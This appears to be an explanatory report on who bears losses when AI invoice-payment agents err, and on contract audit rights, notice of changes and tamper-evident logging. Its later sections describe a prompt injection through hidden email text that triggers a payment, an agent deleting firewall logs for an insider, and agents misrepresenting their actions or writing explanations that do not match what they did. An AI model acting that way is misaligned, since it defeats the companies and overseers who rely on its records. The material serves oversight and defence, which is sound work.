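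Fellows expects employers to remain targets of lawsuits even if Mobley wins, since they make most of the final decisions. The agency theory also depends on the wording of discrimination statutes, so it would not help a supplier with an unpaid invoice.

### Defective software in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024), is tougher on AI makers, but only for certain kinds of harm. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Claimants must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but not that anyone was careless. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), software counts as a product even when customers use it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

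The rules on updates matter most for agents. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect arose after the product left their control, but not if it comes from software they control, including an update, or from the lack of a necessary safety update. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a manufacturer which can still send updates keeps control of the product. Courts can also order defendants to disclose evidence, and can presume the product was defective if a defendant doesn't comply.

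However, only natural persons can claim, and ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive does not cover lost money. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as property damage and the loss of data not used for work. An agent that deletes a family's photographs could therefore expose its vendor to a claim. The unpaid supplier cannot claim under the directive, because it is a company and its loss is purely financial. A company does not become a manufacturer by using an agent, but it can become one if it substantially modifies the product and puts it back on the market, as Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes.

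Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December, and some are running late. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) described Germany as well advanced and Spain as at an early stage. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December. The UK's Law Commission has proposed similar treatment for software, but its consultation runs until January 2027.

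Claimants in the EU depend largely on national law to recover financial losses. The European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, and Jahangir interviewed the Italian MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps this left in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). EU lawmakers are split over whether to bring such rules back, as Stanciuc reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026).

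### What the companies promise each other

Once the company has paid the outsider, its contract with the vendor largely determines what it can recover. Four kinds of term matter most. A warranty is a promise about the quality of the product or service. A service level is a measurable target, and the vendor usually owes a discount, called a service credit, if it misses the target. An indemnity is a promise to cover specified losses or claims. A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other, often to the fees paid over some period.

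Vendors have mostly sold AI on the terms of a software subscription, under which the customer pays for access and is responsible for what it does with the product. That was reasonable while the software only made suggestions. Mayer Brown's *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) argues that an agent built for a specific job, such as handling suppliers' payment inquiries, is closer to an outsourced service. Companies have hired outside firms to run their payroll or accounts for decades, and lawyers already have standard terms for the mistakes those firms' employees make. The law firm compares the two kinds of contract clause by clause:

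| Term | Software subscription | Outsourcing-style contract |
|---|---|---|
| What the vendor supplies | Access to a platform | Defined tasks, with limits on what the agent may do alone |
| Warranty | Often none, because the product comes "as is" | Work of a professional standard, within the law and the agreed limits |
| Service level | Availability, such as 99.99% uptime | Results, such as 99% of invoices processed correctly |
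| Indemnity | Often only for intellectual property claims | Claims caused by the agent exceeding its limits, with exceptions |

A vendor can meet a 99.99% uptime target, which allows about 53 minutes offline a year, even if its agent repeatedly pays fraudulent invoices. A 99% accuracy target is more useful, but at 2,000 invoices a day it still allows 20 mistakes a day. The company should also check whether service credits are its only remedy, since a discount on next month's bill won't replace a lost payment.

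It is less certain how far the market has moved. Mayer Brown proposes a starting point for negotiations but does not count how many vendors accept it. Shelkey (2026), in *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts*, says sophisticated buyers are asking for performance warranties and liability tied to outcomes, and vendors are resisting some of these demands. Shelkey, who negotiates such contracts at the law firm Morgan Lewis, thinks the balance is slowly shifting, at least where AI performs critical tasks. A small company buying a standard product probably has to accept the vendor's terms or find another vendor.

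### A $300,000 update

Suppose the company pays its vendor $60,000 a year for the invoice agent. The agent holds changes to bank details until a person has checked them, but an update from the vendor accidentally removes this safeguard. A fraudster then sends a letter in the name of a large supplier, giving new bank details. The agent accepts them and, over two weeks, pays 40 invoices of $7,500 each into the new account. Every payment is below the company's limit. The bank recovers nothing, so the company has lost $300,000 and still owes the supplier the same amount.

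The vendor's contribution depends on the contract. The figures below assume that the company can prove the update caused the loss and that the outsourcing-style indemnity expressly covers misdirected payments.

| Contract | Vendor bears | Company bears |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription, and the "as is" clause defeats the claim | $0 | $300,000 |
| Subscription, claim succeeds, cap of twelve months' fees | $60,000 | $240,000 |
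| Outsourcing-style indemnity, cap of three years' fees | $180,000 | $120,000 |
| Outsourcing-style indemnity, cap of $1 million | $300,000 | $0 |
| The same, but company reviewers had approved four of the payments | $270,000 | $30,000 |

The supplier can demand its $300,000 from the company in every case. If the vendor goes bankrupt, the company bears the whole loss, whatever the vendor promised in the contract.

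The assumption about misdirected payments is important because indemnities usually cover claims by third parties, and the vendor could argue that the supplier is only asking for money the company always owed. The double payment would then be the company's own loss, which the indemnity would not cover. Under many contracts, the vendor could also argue that the loss was indirect and that the company waived claims for indirect losses when it signed. Anyone buying a payment agent should have the contract list misdirected payments as a loss the vendor will cover.

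The last row comes from an exception that Mayer Brown suggests offering to vendors for actions that the agent escalated and a person at the company approved. It also suggests exceptions for faulty company data and for the company's mistakes in configuring the agent. All three sound fair, but the exception for approved actions can leave the company worse off under the contract than if nobody had reviewed the action. A reviewer who approves a payment within seconds may catch nothing and still shift $7,500 of loss from the vendor to the company. The company could ask for the exception to apply only when the reviewer had the information needed to spot the problem.

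### Why vendors resist

A vendor with 50 such customers earns $3 million a year from them. If the same update costs each of them $300,000, full indemnities would total $15 million, or five years' revenue. Even with every claim capped at twelve months' fees, the vendor would lose a whole year's revenue. An outsourcing firm is less exposed to simultaneous claims because its clerks seldom all make the same mistake at once.

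If the fault lies in the AI model, the vendor will want to recover its losses from the model developer, but indemnities from AI providers are typically narrow and heavily conditioned, according to Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026). That guide concerns integrators, the firms that build and install agents for other companies. Integrators tend to refuse broad guarantees because an agent's behaviour may depend on the customer's poor data, unwritten rules or a change to somebody else's model. Generative AI's output also varies, so one successful test proves little, and neither side can estimate the risk well. These reasons apply to vendors too. A common compromise is a "super cap", a higher liability limit for certain kinds of loss.

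### Who should bear the loss

The argument for leaving the loss with the deployer is that its decisions turned a software fault into a financial loss. The company chose to let an agent pay suppliers, gave it permission both to change accounts and to release money, and decided how many payments to review. It also keeps the savings from using the agent. Often it can prevent the loss cheaply. For example, its banking system could have held any payment to a new account for two days and alerted the payments supervisor, who would then have had a chance to stop the fraud despite the update. A company that expects to bear its own losses has good reason to take such precautions.

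But this rule gives the vendor little reason beyond its reputation to test updates carefully. All 50 customers would have to test the same change separately, and most couldn't do it well because they cannot see the model or the vendor's instructions to it. The vendor can find the fault once and fix it for everyone. If it has to pay for the damage, it is more likely to try updates on a few customers first and warn the rest of what is changing.

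Full vendor liability also has drawbacks. A company with a $1 million indemnity may stop using the two-day hold. Vendors would raise their prices or forbid riskier uses, and a small vendor might be unable to make a credible promise to cover losses. Shifting liability to the model developer adds another problem, because the developer may be the only party able to correct the model but may not know that one of the thousands of products built on its model pays invoices.

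Mayer Brown's guide to integration deals suggests aligning responsibility with control, so that whoever has the right and the practical ability to make a decision bears more of the risk. This seems right between companies, though it will rarely give a clear answer. In this case, the vendor controlled the update and the company controlled the permissions. The vendor could reasonably bear most of the loss if it gave no warning, and the company could reasonably bear more if it knew the safeguard was gone and kept the agent running.

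The supplier should not have to wait until that argument is settled. It knows who its customer is, but cannot tell whether a model, an update or a permission misdirected its money. The better rule is for the deployer to pay outsiders first, then recover what it can from the vendor. Outsiders also need a direct claim against the vendor where the deployer cannot pay or, as in Lin's hypothetical, has done nothing unlawful.

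### What insurance might cover

Insurance could cover some of the company's loss above the vendor's cap, but there is little good evidence on what insurers will cover. According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, an Italian decree in force since 30 September 2026 gives people harmed by AI systems a direct claim against liability insurers and a rebuttable presumption of causation. The direct claim helps only if a policy covers the harm. In California, the Senate analysis of AB 316 warned that public agencies might face higher premiums as litigation increased.

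One faulty update from a vendor with 50 customers can produce claims from all of them at once, which is a problem for insurers as well as the vendor. A company relying on an existing policy should ask its insurer whether a payment by an AI agent counts as employee error, computer fraud or neither. It should also ask its bank who bears the losses its agents cause, since ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear them. Whoever the company asks to pay will want proof of what went wrong. The vendor holds much of the evidence about an update, so the company needs to have a right to inspect that evidence in place before anything goes wrong.

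## Rights to inspect and audit in contracts

An audit right entitles one party, under a contract or a law, to inspect another party's records, systems or staff. The company that lost $300,000 would need one to find out what the vendor tested before the faulty update, when the vendor noticed that the check on bank details was missing, and whether other customers had already complained. A court may eventually order the vendor to produce this evidence, but the company has to decide within days whether to keep the agent running.

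Software subscriptions often give customers much weaker audit rights. According to Mayer Brown, the customer may get only a SOC report, which an outside accountant prepares for all of the vendor's customers. The contract may even let the vendor audit the customer, to check whether more people use the software than the customer has paid for.

### What an audit clause has to settle

A right to "audit compliance with this agreement" can be narrower than it sounds, because it covers only what the vendor has promised. If that is only access to a platform, an auditor can confirm that the platform was online but nothing more. The contract therefore needs to list what the company wants to see.

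ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026), a guide from a company that sells contract-review software, includes a sample audit clause for buyers. The clause covers the supplier's models, training data, decision processes and outside AI tools, and gives the auditor access to documents, logs and staff. Suppliers tend to resist this, so ThoughtRiver suggests a compromise that limits audits to data use, training restrictions and security. That would be too narrow for the invoice company, because an auditor could check whether the vendor stores invoices securely and never trains on them, but not whether the agent pays the right account.

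The company's list of what it can audit should include the agent's logs, test results from before each release, incident reports, and the history of changes to the model, its instructions and its safeguards. It should also include interviews with staff, because a change history may show that someone removed a safeguard without showing why. Mayer Brown recommends requiring decision logs in a structured, legible form. Otherwise the vendor can meet its obligation by handing over millions of lines that nobody can search. The clause also needs a retention period. If the vendor deletes logs after 30 days and a supplier complains after 60, the company will have no logs to inspect.

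Contracts often call for a "mutually agreed" auditor, which lets the vendor delay an audit by rejecting one name after another. The company is safer choosing the auditor itself and letting the vendor object only on stated grounds, such as the auditor's work for a competitor.

ThoughtRiver's sample clause requires ten business days' notice, and its compromise version allows one audit a year. Both terms are reasonable for a routine inspection. If the company suspects fraud, though, the agent would make another 20,000 payments during the notice period, and the vendor would have time to alter its records. The company needs a shorter notice period for emergencies, and the vendor should have to preserve evidence as soon as it receives notice. ThoughtRiver also warns against clauses that permit only on-site audits, which can be impractical for a cloud service.

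The contract should allow the company an extra audit after events it can observe, such as a misdirected payment or a month of accuracy below the agreed target. If the contract requires evidence of a material breach first, the company has to prove the breach before it can use an audit to find out whether one occurred.

Even the sample clause is unclear about who pays for an audit. Under it, the supplier pays "unless non-compliance is identified", in which case the customer's reasonable costs "shall be reimbursed". The word "unless" implies that a finding of non-compliance changes who pays, but the supplier apparently pays either way. The drafter probably meant the customer to pay unless the audit found a breach, but the parties could dispute this. An audit clause can also fail on cost if it lets the vendor charge any rate for its employees' time.

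The right to inspect and audit should extend to the vendor's subcontractors. If a vendor offers access only "to the extent its suppliers permit", the customer has no guaranteed access to the companies whose services the product depends on.

The contract needs to require action when an audit finds a problem. If it only requires the parties to "discuss the findings in good faith", an agent that pays invoices can keep doing so while they talk. National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026) lists stronger remedies, including closer monitoring, a return to the previous model, and termination.

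### Four models to borrow from

The strongest audit right comes from financial regulation. Article 30 of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA; European Union, 2022), which covers banks, insurers and other financial firms, requires certain contracts with technology providers to grant "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". The firm, an auditor it appoints and its regulator all have these rights, and they may copy relevant documents on site if these are critical to the provider's operations. The provider can't use another contract or an internal policy to limit these rights in practice.

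DORA requires inspection and audit rights only in contracts for services that support critical or important functions. Other technology contracts need fewer terms, as the Dutch financial regulator AFM explains. A bank that classifies its payment agent as unimportant therefore loses the automatic right to inspect it. Someone who submitted a question to EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions supervisor, called the word "unrestricted" in DORA "very troublesome" and argued that it conflicted with more detailed rules made under the Act. DORA does allow the parties to agree on other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect other clients' rights.

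Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers far more companies. It applies when a vendor processes personal data on a customer's behalf, such as the details on a self-employed plumber's invoice. The vendor must provide the information needed to show that it meets its obligations under the article, and must allow audits by the customer or an auditor the customer appoints. It needs the customer's authorisation before it brings in another processor, must impose the same data protection duties on that processor, and remains liable to the customer for that processor's failures. Article 28 doesn't set the frequency, notice period or division of costs for audits, so the contract has to settle them. An audit under Article 28 would cover how the vendor handles personal data, but mostly not whether the agent matched an invoice to the right delivery.

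The EU's model contractual clauses for buying AI are voluntary templates for public bodies. A group of public buyers updated them in March 2025 (Inside Privacy, *EU’s Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*). There is one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. Only the high-risk version contains comprehensive audit terms (IAPP, *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*). The invoice company would probably be outside the high-risk category, but private companies can borrow individual clauses (JD Supra, *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU*). The definition of the AI system is useful to copy because it includes any new version, so the vendor's duties continue after an update (European Commission, 2025). In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells criticises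 the templates. They do not make up a full contract, and Sanchez-Graells finds the official commentary unhelpful on how to fit them into one.

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing contracts for federal agencies, relies more on testing. Its first draft of an AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), let the government test a contractor's system at any time with benchmarks it could keep secret. Contractors also had to supply documents on request, but the draft gave the government no right to visit their premises or question their staff.

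GSA issued the final clause on 28 September. It keeps the government's right to run automated tests and lets the government suspend use of the model at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor dealt with the performance problem. The final clause also overrides conflicting click-through terms, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

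For agents, GSA's contract clause requires the system to provide a summary of the steps it records, including through an audit trail, but not an explanation of the model's internal reasoning, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. The March draft gave the government ownership of logs as part of the system's output. GSA removed logs and metadata from the definition of output in the final version, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). A company copying the clause should therefore add a right to keep its own copy of the log.

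GSA has applied the final clause to new solicitations since 19 October as a class deviation, which lets it depart from its own regulation before formal rulemaking. Such a deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation (Koses, 2026, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*). The formal rulemaking was still a separate process in mid-November (Legal 500, 2026, *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause*).

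| Model | Who has to use it | What the buyer can check | Main weakness for the invoice company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, Article 30 | EU financial firms, for critical or important functions | Records and systems, through inspection and audit | Does not apply, because the company is not a financial firm |
| GDPR, Article 28 | Organisations whose vendors process personal data for them | How the vendor meets its data protection duties | Does not cover the accuracy of most payments |
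| EU model clauses | Nobody, since they are voluntary | Detailed audit terms in the high-risk version only | The lighter version has fewer audit terms |
| GSA clause | Contractors selling covered AI systems through GSA | The system's behaviour, through automated tests, and its recorded steps | Written for a buyer with much more bargaining power |

### Notice before the agent changes

A model may be updated a week after an annual audit, so the GSA clause requires 30 calendar days' written notice of a material change, such as adding or replacing a model, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). If a provider announces that it will withdraw a model, the contractor must pass this on within five business days. The contractor must also report material violations of the clause and incidents affecting government data within 72 hours of discovering them.

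A rule about replacing models would not have covered the $300,000 update, because the vendor removed a safeguard without changing the model. FedScoop reports a separate rule that gives the contractor seven calendar days to tell the government about changes that materially reduce safeguards or degrade performance. In the March draft, that period began only when the contractor identified the change. The invoice company was losing four $7,500 payments each working day, so a notice seven days after the fraud began would have arrived after the company had lost about $150,000.

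The company needs advance notice of any planned change to the model, its instructions, its tools or its safeguards, and time to try the new version before the vendor withdraws the old one. GSA's March draft asked contractors to make a reasonable effort to provide both versions side by side for 30 days before a major replacement and 15 days before a minor one. For accidental changes, the vendor can only promise to report them quickly. Tucker Ellis' *The AI Vendor Contract Is Becoming More Important Than the Privacy Policy* (2026) recommends a 24-to-48-hour deadline for reporting security incidents, and the same deadline would suit a safeguard that has stopped working.

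### What vendors object to

Vendors have good reasons to resist an unlimited audit right. Their instructions to the model and their test methods may be trade secrets, and an auditor who works for several companies could reveal them to a competitor. ThoughtRiver suggests excluding model architecture and the sources of training data from audits unless there is evidence of a breach. The invoice company can still learn most of what it needs from version numbers, test results and the agent's actions. The exclusion would go too far if the vendor could also label its safeguards a trade secret.

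A secure review room can deal with much of the remaining conflict over sensitive material. The auditor reads the material on the vendor's equipment, under a confidentiality agreement, and reports conclusions without taking it away. But nobody can check those conclusions later if the vendor alters the files. The vendor could keep a sealed copy of everything the auditor saw and release it only in a dispute. DORA includes a right to copy critical documents, and a bank could not simply replace that right with a review room that forbids copying.

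A second concern is that an audit may expose other customers' data. If the vendor stores every customer's logs together, an auditor looking for one company's payments may see another's suppliers. A vendor that cannot separate customers' records also has a security problem. The GSA clause requires contractors to keep government data logically separate from other customers' data, and a vendor that does this can open one customer's records without exposing the rest.

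Repeated audits also take up the vendor's time. If 50 customers each send an auditor for three days a year, the vendor spends 150 days hosting them, mostly answering the same questions. Customers can instead share one auditor and one report. If a thorough inspection costs $50,000, each of the 50 customers would pay $1,000. The EU's DORA rules allow such pooled audits. They work well for the model, the release process and anything else all customers share, but each customer still has to examine its own configuration. A pooled auditor would probably not notice that one company had let its agent both change bank details and release payments.

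The burden of audit rights can also outweigh their benefit. ThoughtRiver, which sells to the companies that negotiate these clauses, advises using audit rights sparingly and tying each one to a specific business problem. Mayer Brown similarly suggests working out before signing how an audit would test the vendor's work, then asking for the rights that audit requires. A company that would not know what to do with the model's weights has no reason to use its bargaining power to get them.

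### What a certificate leaves unchecked

Vendors often offer a certificate instead of an inspection. For AI, the best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI. A certificate shows that an outside body examined this system, within a stated scope, and found it met the standard. It is worth having because a vendor with no one responsible for risk and no process for correcting faults would struggle to get one.

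The certificate does not show that a particular agent pays invoices correctly. The certification body periodically checks samples of the vendor's work, so it may never examine the update that removed the check on bank details. The vendor in the example could have held a valid certificate throughout the two weeks of fraud. The certificate may also cover a different product, and it is not evidence about the company that trained the model.

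A SOC 2 report contains more detail, but the customer has to read it. Every such report covers security, but the vendor can leave out the other categories. One of these is processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately and is the category closest to the invoice company's problem. A Type 1 report describes controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also tests how they worked over a period. Either type can exclude the vendor's own suppliers.

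The GSA clause lets contractors use certificates, audit material and subcontractors' own statements to show that they chose and oversaw subcontractors carefully. This saves work, but a subcontractor's statement about itself is weak evidence. Under DORA's stricter rules for critical functions, a financial firm may use certificates and the provider's audit reports but can't rely on them alone over time. The invoice company could sensibly do the same by accepting certificates for general security and keeping its own right to inspect whatever affects payments.

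### No contract with the model developer

The chain most often breaks between the vendor and the model developer. The company has a contract with the vendor, and the vendor has one with the developer, but the company and the developer have no contract with each other. If the developer replaces the model, the company can demand an explanation only from the vendor, which may know little more than what is in the release notes. National Law Review warns that the developer's terms may also conflict with the customer's needs.

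A vendor that gets 14 days' notice of a model change from the developer can honestly promise its customers 30 days only if it can keep using the old model for longer, perhaps by hosting it itself. If it can't, the customer should find out the real notice period before signing and plan its tests to fit.

One remedy is to pass the vendor's duties down the supply chain, which lawyers call flow-down. GSA's June draft would have passed duties down according to each company's role, including that of model developer. The contractors' association PSC (2026) objected that this would be unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A vendor that downloads such a model may have no relationship with its developer beyond a standard licence. The final clause applies flow-down only to subcontractors that handle government data. FedScoop reported that Nvidia's Bruce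 Andrews had argued for this, telling GSA that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship".

That rule protects data sensibly, but it is less useful for finding faults. The developer has duties if the invoices pass through its servers, but not if the vendor runs a downloaded model on its own servers, even when a flaw from the model's training causes the wrong payment.

The other remedy is to hold the vendor responsible for the whole product. Legal 500 notes that contractors may have to meet GSA's requirements even when they do not control the underlying model. National Law Review similarly recommends making vendors responsible for their subcontractors, since the vendor chose them and is better placed to check them. The customer then has someone to claim against but still lacks the developer's records. A large customer may be able to negotiate directly with the developer.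 Most customers can more realistically require the vendor to obtain what evidence it can and disclose what the developer refused to provide.

The company can also test a copy of the agent. Each night it could run 200 old invoices with known answers through the copy, along with 20 forged letters announcing new bank details. This requires a test environment but no access to the model. If the agent accepted the forged letters the night after the faulty update, the company could stop it the next morning. A fraud that began on the day of the update would then have cost about $30,000 instead of $300,000. Such tests can also reveal an unannounced model change, though they catch only the kinds of error someone thought to include.

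### A clause for the invoice company

In plain words, the company could ask its vendor to agree to these terms:

1. The vendor keeps the agent's logs, test results, incident reports and change history for two years. It supplies them in searchable form within five business days of a request, and the company may keep copies.
2. Once a year, on ten business days' notice, the company or its auditor may inspect these records, test the agent and question the staff responsible for it. The vendor may reject an auditor only for working for a competitor or refusing to sign a confidentiality agreement.
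3. The company may inspect again on two business days' notice after a misdirected payment, a month below the accuracy target or a failure to announce a change. The vendor must preserve all relevant records from the moment it receives the notice.
4. The vendor gives 30 days' written notice before changing the model or any instruction, tool or safeguard that affects payments. During that time the company can test the new version and keep using the old one. The vendor may install an urgent security fix at once if it informs the company the same day.
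5. The vendor reports any incident or accidental loss of a safeguard within 24 hours of discovering it.
6. The vendor names every company whose model or service the agent depends on, obtains the rights it needs from them to keep these promises, and answers for their failures as its own.
7. An audit fails if it finds that the agent can exceed its written limits or pay an account that nobody has verified. The company may then suspend the agent immediately and pay no fees until the agent passes a new test. If it has not passed within 30 days, the company may end the contract and recover any fees paid in advance.
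8. Each side pays its own costs for an audit, but the vendor pays the company's reasonable costs if the agent fails.

Without the seventh term, the right to suspend, the company could still switch the agent off whenever it liked, but it would go on paying $5,000 a month for an agent it did not trust. The finance director would then have a reason to turn the agent back on too soon.

A customer paying $60,000 a year will probably not get all eight terms. It could give up the annual inspection first, since a $20,000 audit would cost a third of the subscription. Copies of the logs, notice of changes and suspension without fees would cost the vendor less to grant, and the customer could use them every week.

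## Records and access an audit needs

A right to inspect the vendor's records is of little use if the necessary information was never logged, so the company has to decide what to record before the agent makes its first payment. A good way to decide is to follow one payment and list what a stranger would need to reconstruct it a year later.

### One payment, reconstructed

Suppose the agent pays €4,200 to a packaging supplier on a Tuesday morning, and the supplier later says that the money never arrived. An auditor would need these records:

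| What the auditor asks | What the record should contain | Who or what should write it |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the payment? | The person who delegated the authority, its limits and its expiry date | The system that issues permissions |
| Which agent acted? | The agent's own identity and the number of that morning's run | The system that issues permissions |
| Which version was running? | Versions of the model, instructions, tools, safeguards and payment policy | The vendor, and the company for its own policy |
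| What did the agent read? | The invoice, order, delivery record and bank details as they stood that morning | The accounting system |
| What did it do? | Every tool call, with the amount, the receiving account, the time and the reply | The agent's software and the systems it called |
| Did a person approve it? | The approver, the time, and the exact payment on the screen | The approval system |
| What happened? | The transfer, its reference and any later recall | The bank |

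All of these records have to carry the same reference number. Otherwise the auditor must match them by time and amount, which is slow and error-prone when a payment goes out every 14 seconds.

The agent's inputs are easy to record badly. If the log holds only a link to the supplier's file, an auditor who follows it a year later will see the current bank details instead of those the agent read. Version numbers can also mislead. The update that cost the company $300,000 removed a safeguard but did not change the model, so a log that recorded only the model version would have shown no change.

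Audit records also need the details of each tool call. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines a draft internet standard for agents' identities, which lists seven minimum fields for an audit record. The fields include the action the agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A company could therefore meet the minimum with a log showing that the agent asked to make a payment, but not to which account. The draft may still change. It replaced an earlier draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), only in September.

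The technical records also have to be linked to people's decisions. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events to owners, approvals and waivers. Waivers are easy to forget, but if the head of accounts payable had exempted the packaging supplier from the delivery check, a payment without a delivery record would look like a fault to anyone who had not seen the exemption.

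### A person's act or the agent's

Giving the agent its own identity helps an auditor separate its acts from the clerk's, but only if nobody else uses that identity. Zhao describes a hypothetical firm whose mail gateway shows four external emails from an agent's account, while the agent's log contains three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that isn't logged, the log may have lost an entry, or an employee may have used the account. Because the account is shared, the firm cannot tell which. A clerk who can log in as the invoice agent could make a payment that would be blamed on the agent.

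A logged approval can also be weak evidence that a person authorised an action. In another of Zhao's cases, the agent's log contains a user's confirmation from the chat window, but the server that issues permissions has none covering the email. The entry shows only that the agent's interface registered a confirmation under that user's account. Zhao would have the server record the approval separately and tie it to the particular recipient and attachment. For the invoice agent, the approval would have to name the amount and the receiving account. If the agent then changed the account, the approval would no longer cover the payment.

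A valid credential does not prove that the user authorised an action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains hidden text that requests a payment. The agent hands the request to a second agent that deals with finance, but does not pass on the read-only restriction. The payment system receives a valid credential and pays. It can verify which agent is calling, but not that the user asked only for a summary. The record therefore has to carry the original instruction and its limits through every handover.

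Even a perfect approval record doesn't show what the approver understood. An auditor can establish that the payments supervisor saw the new account number and gave approval, but would have to ask the supervisor whether they noticed that the number was new.

### Records the agent cannot change

The joint guidance published in May 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies includes a scenario in which an agent that installs security patches can write to almost any file on a company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, which destroys the evidence in the logs.

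The agencies recommend running agents in environments with no write access to logs. If anyone asks an agent to delete logs or audit records, the system should hold the request until a person reviews and approves it. In practice, a separate service has to receive each entry and store it where the agent can't edit or delete it. The people who run the agent shouldn't be able to change or delete entries either, since they may have something to hide.

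The guidance asks operators to log a great deal:

- the tools an agent used, the information it retrieved and the results, in a form people can read
- changes to identities and privileges
- exchanges between agents, in one unified log
- internal processes as well as inputs and outputs

It also recommends several independent monitoring systems, so that operators can compare an agent's reports with other evidence. This advice is sensible, but the agencies leave each organisation to decide which log entries matter, even though they warn that agents' logs can be large, repetitive and loosely structured. The invoice company could reasonably start with the table above.

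A common way to protect stored entries is a hash chain. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it changes if anyone alters the data. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so an edit to an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. However, someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and then recompute every later hash. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents from a separate machine, lets operators store the latest hash outside the system to address this. The invoice company could email the latest hash to its auditor every evening, so that anyone who later rewrote the log would also have to change the auditor's copy to hide it.

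A hash chain can reveal changes to existing log entries, but not whether the log was complete or true to begin with. The tamper-evident logging design in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. Zhao reports an experiment by Dai and colleagues that introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into a log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log exposed none of them, while a log kept outside the software exposed all 28. The test was small, but the result is unsurprising, because an entry that was never written leaves no broken link, and a false entry can be hashed as easily as a true one.

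The invoice company's bank statement is an excellent outside record to check against the agent's log. The company should compare them in both directions. A payment on the statement with no log entry means that the log is incomplete or that someone else paid. A logged payment that is missing from the statement means that the log is wrong or the transfer failed.

Suppose a company tells an auditor that a person approves every payment to a new account. Zhao argues that such a claim is checkable only if four things are fixed before anyone opens the records: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. A single payment to a new account with no recorded approval then refutes the claim, provided the approval log is complete for that period. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence covering every such payment. If a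 week of approval records is missing, the auditor should conclude that nobody can tell whether the claim held that week, and should report the lost records as a separate fault without assuming that the approvals were missing too.

### What the EU will require

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically for as long as they exist. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of daily operation. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems must decide for themselves which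 events are relevant.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs they control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, as the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen explains. Under the European Commission's text, deployers must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, though data protection law may require a different period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

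Control over the logs is likely to be a problem with agents. A vendor that hosts the agent may control the log of tool calls, while the company controls only the approvals and bank records. Each could then keep the records the law requires and still be unable to reconstruct a payment alone, so the company needs its contractual right to copies of the vendor's log.

Article 12's requirements are open to interpretation. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs are inadequate when people and AI work together, because many failures come from confused roles or poor oversight. It proposes recording transfers of authority, the checkpoints people actually used, and who was responsible for the final decision. These records would be useful, but Article 12 does not mention them, and a regulator could read it more narrowly. Technical standards may reduce the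 disagreement. In September 2026, the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage, and its European counterpart was awaiting approval.

Article 12 will apply from the same dates as Article 26, and the invoice agent will probably fall outside both. Keeping records for only six months would be a poor choice for the company anyway, because a supplier that reconciles its accounts once a year may complain after ten months.

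### The agent's own explanation

Many agents write out their reasoning as they work. For the €4,200 payment, the agent might write, "Invoice matches the order and delivery record 8812, so I will release the payment." This gives an auditor useful but weak evidence of why the agent paid. The text is another output of the same model, which can produce a plausible reason for a decision that depended on something else.

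Shi and DiFranzo warn that the system that takes an action may also write the explanation and confidence statement used to justify it. The six agencies note that AI systems have given false information and that an agent may misrepresent its actions. They recommend monitoring for differences between what an agent says it intends to do and what it is observed doing.

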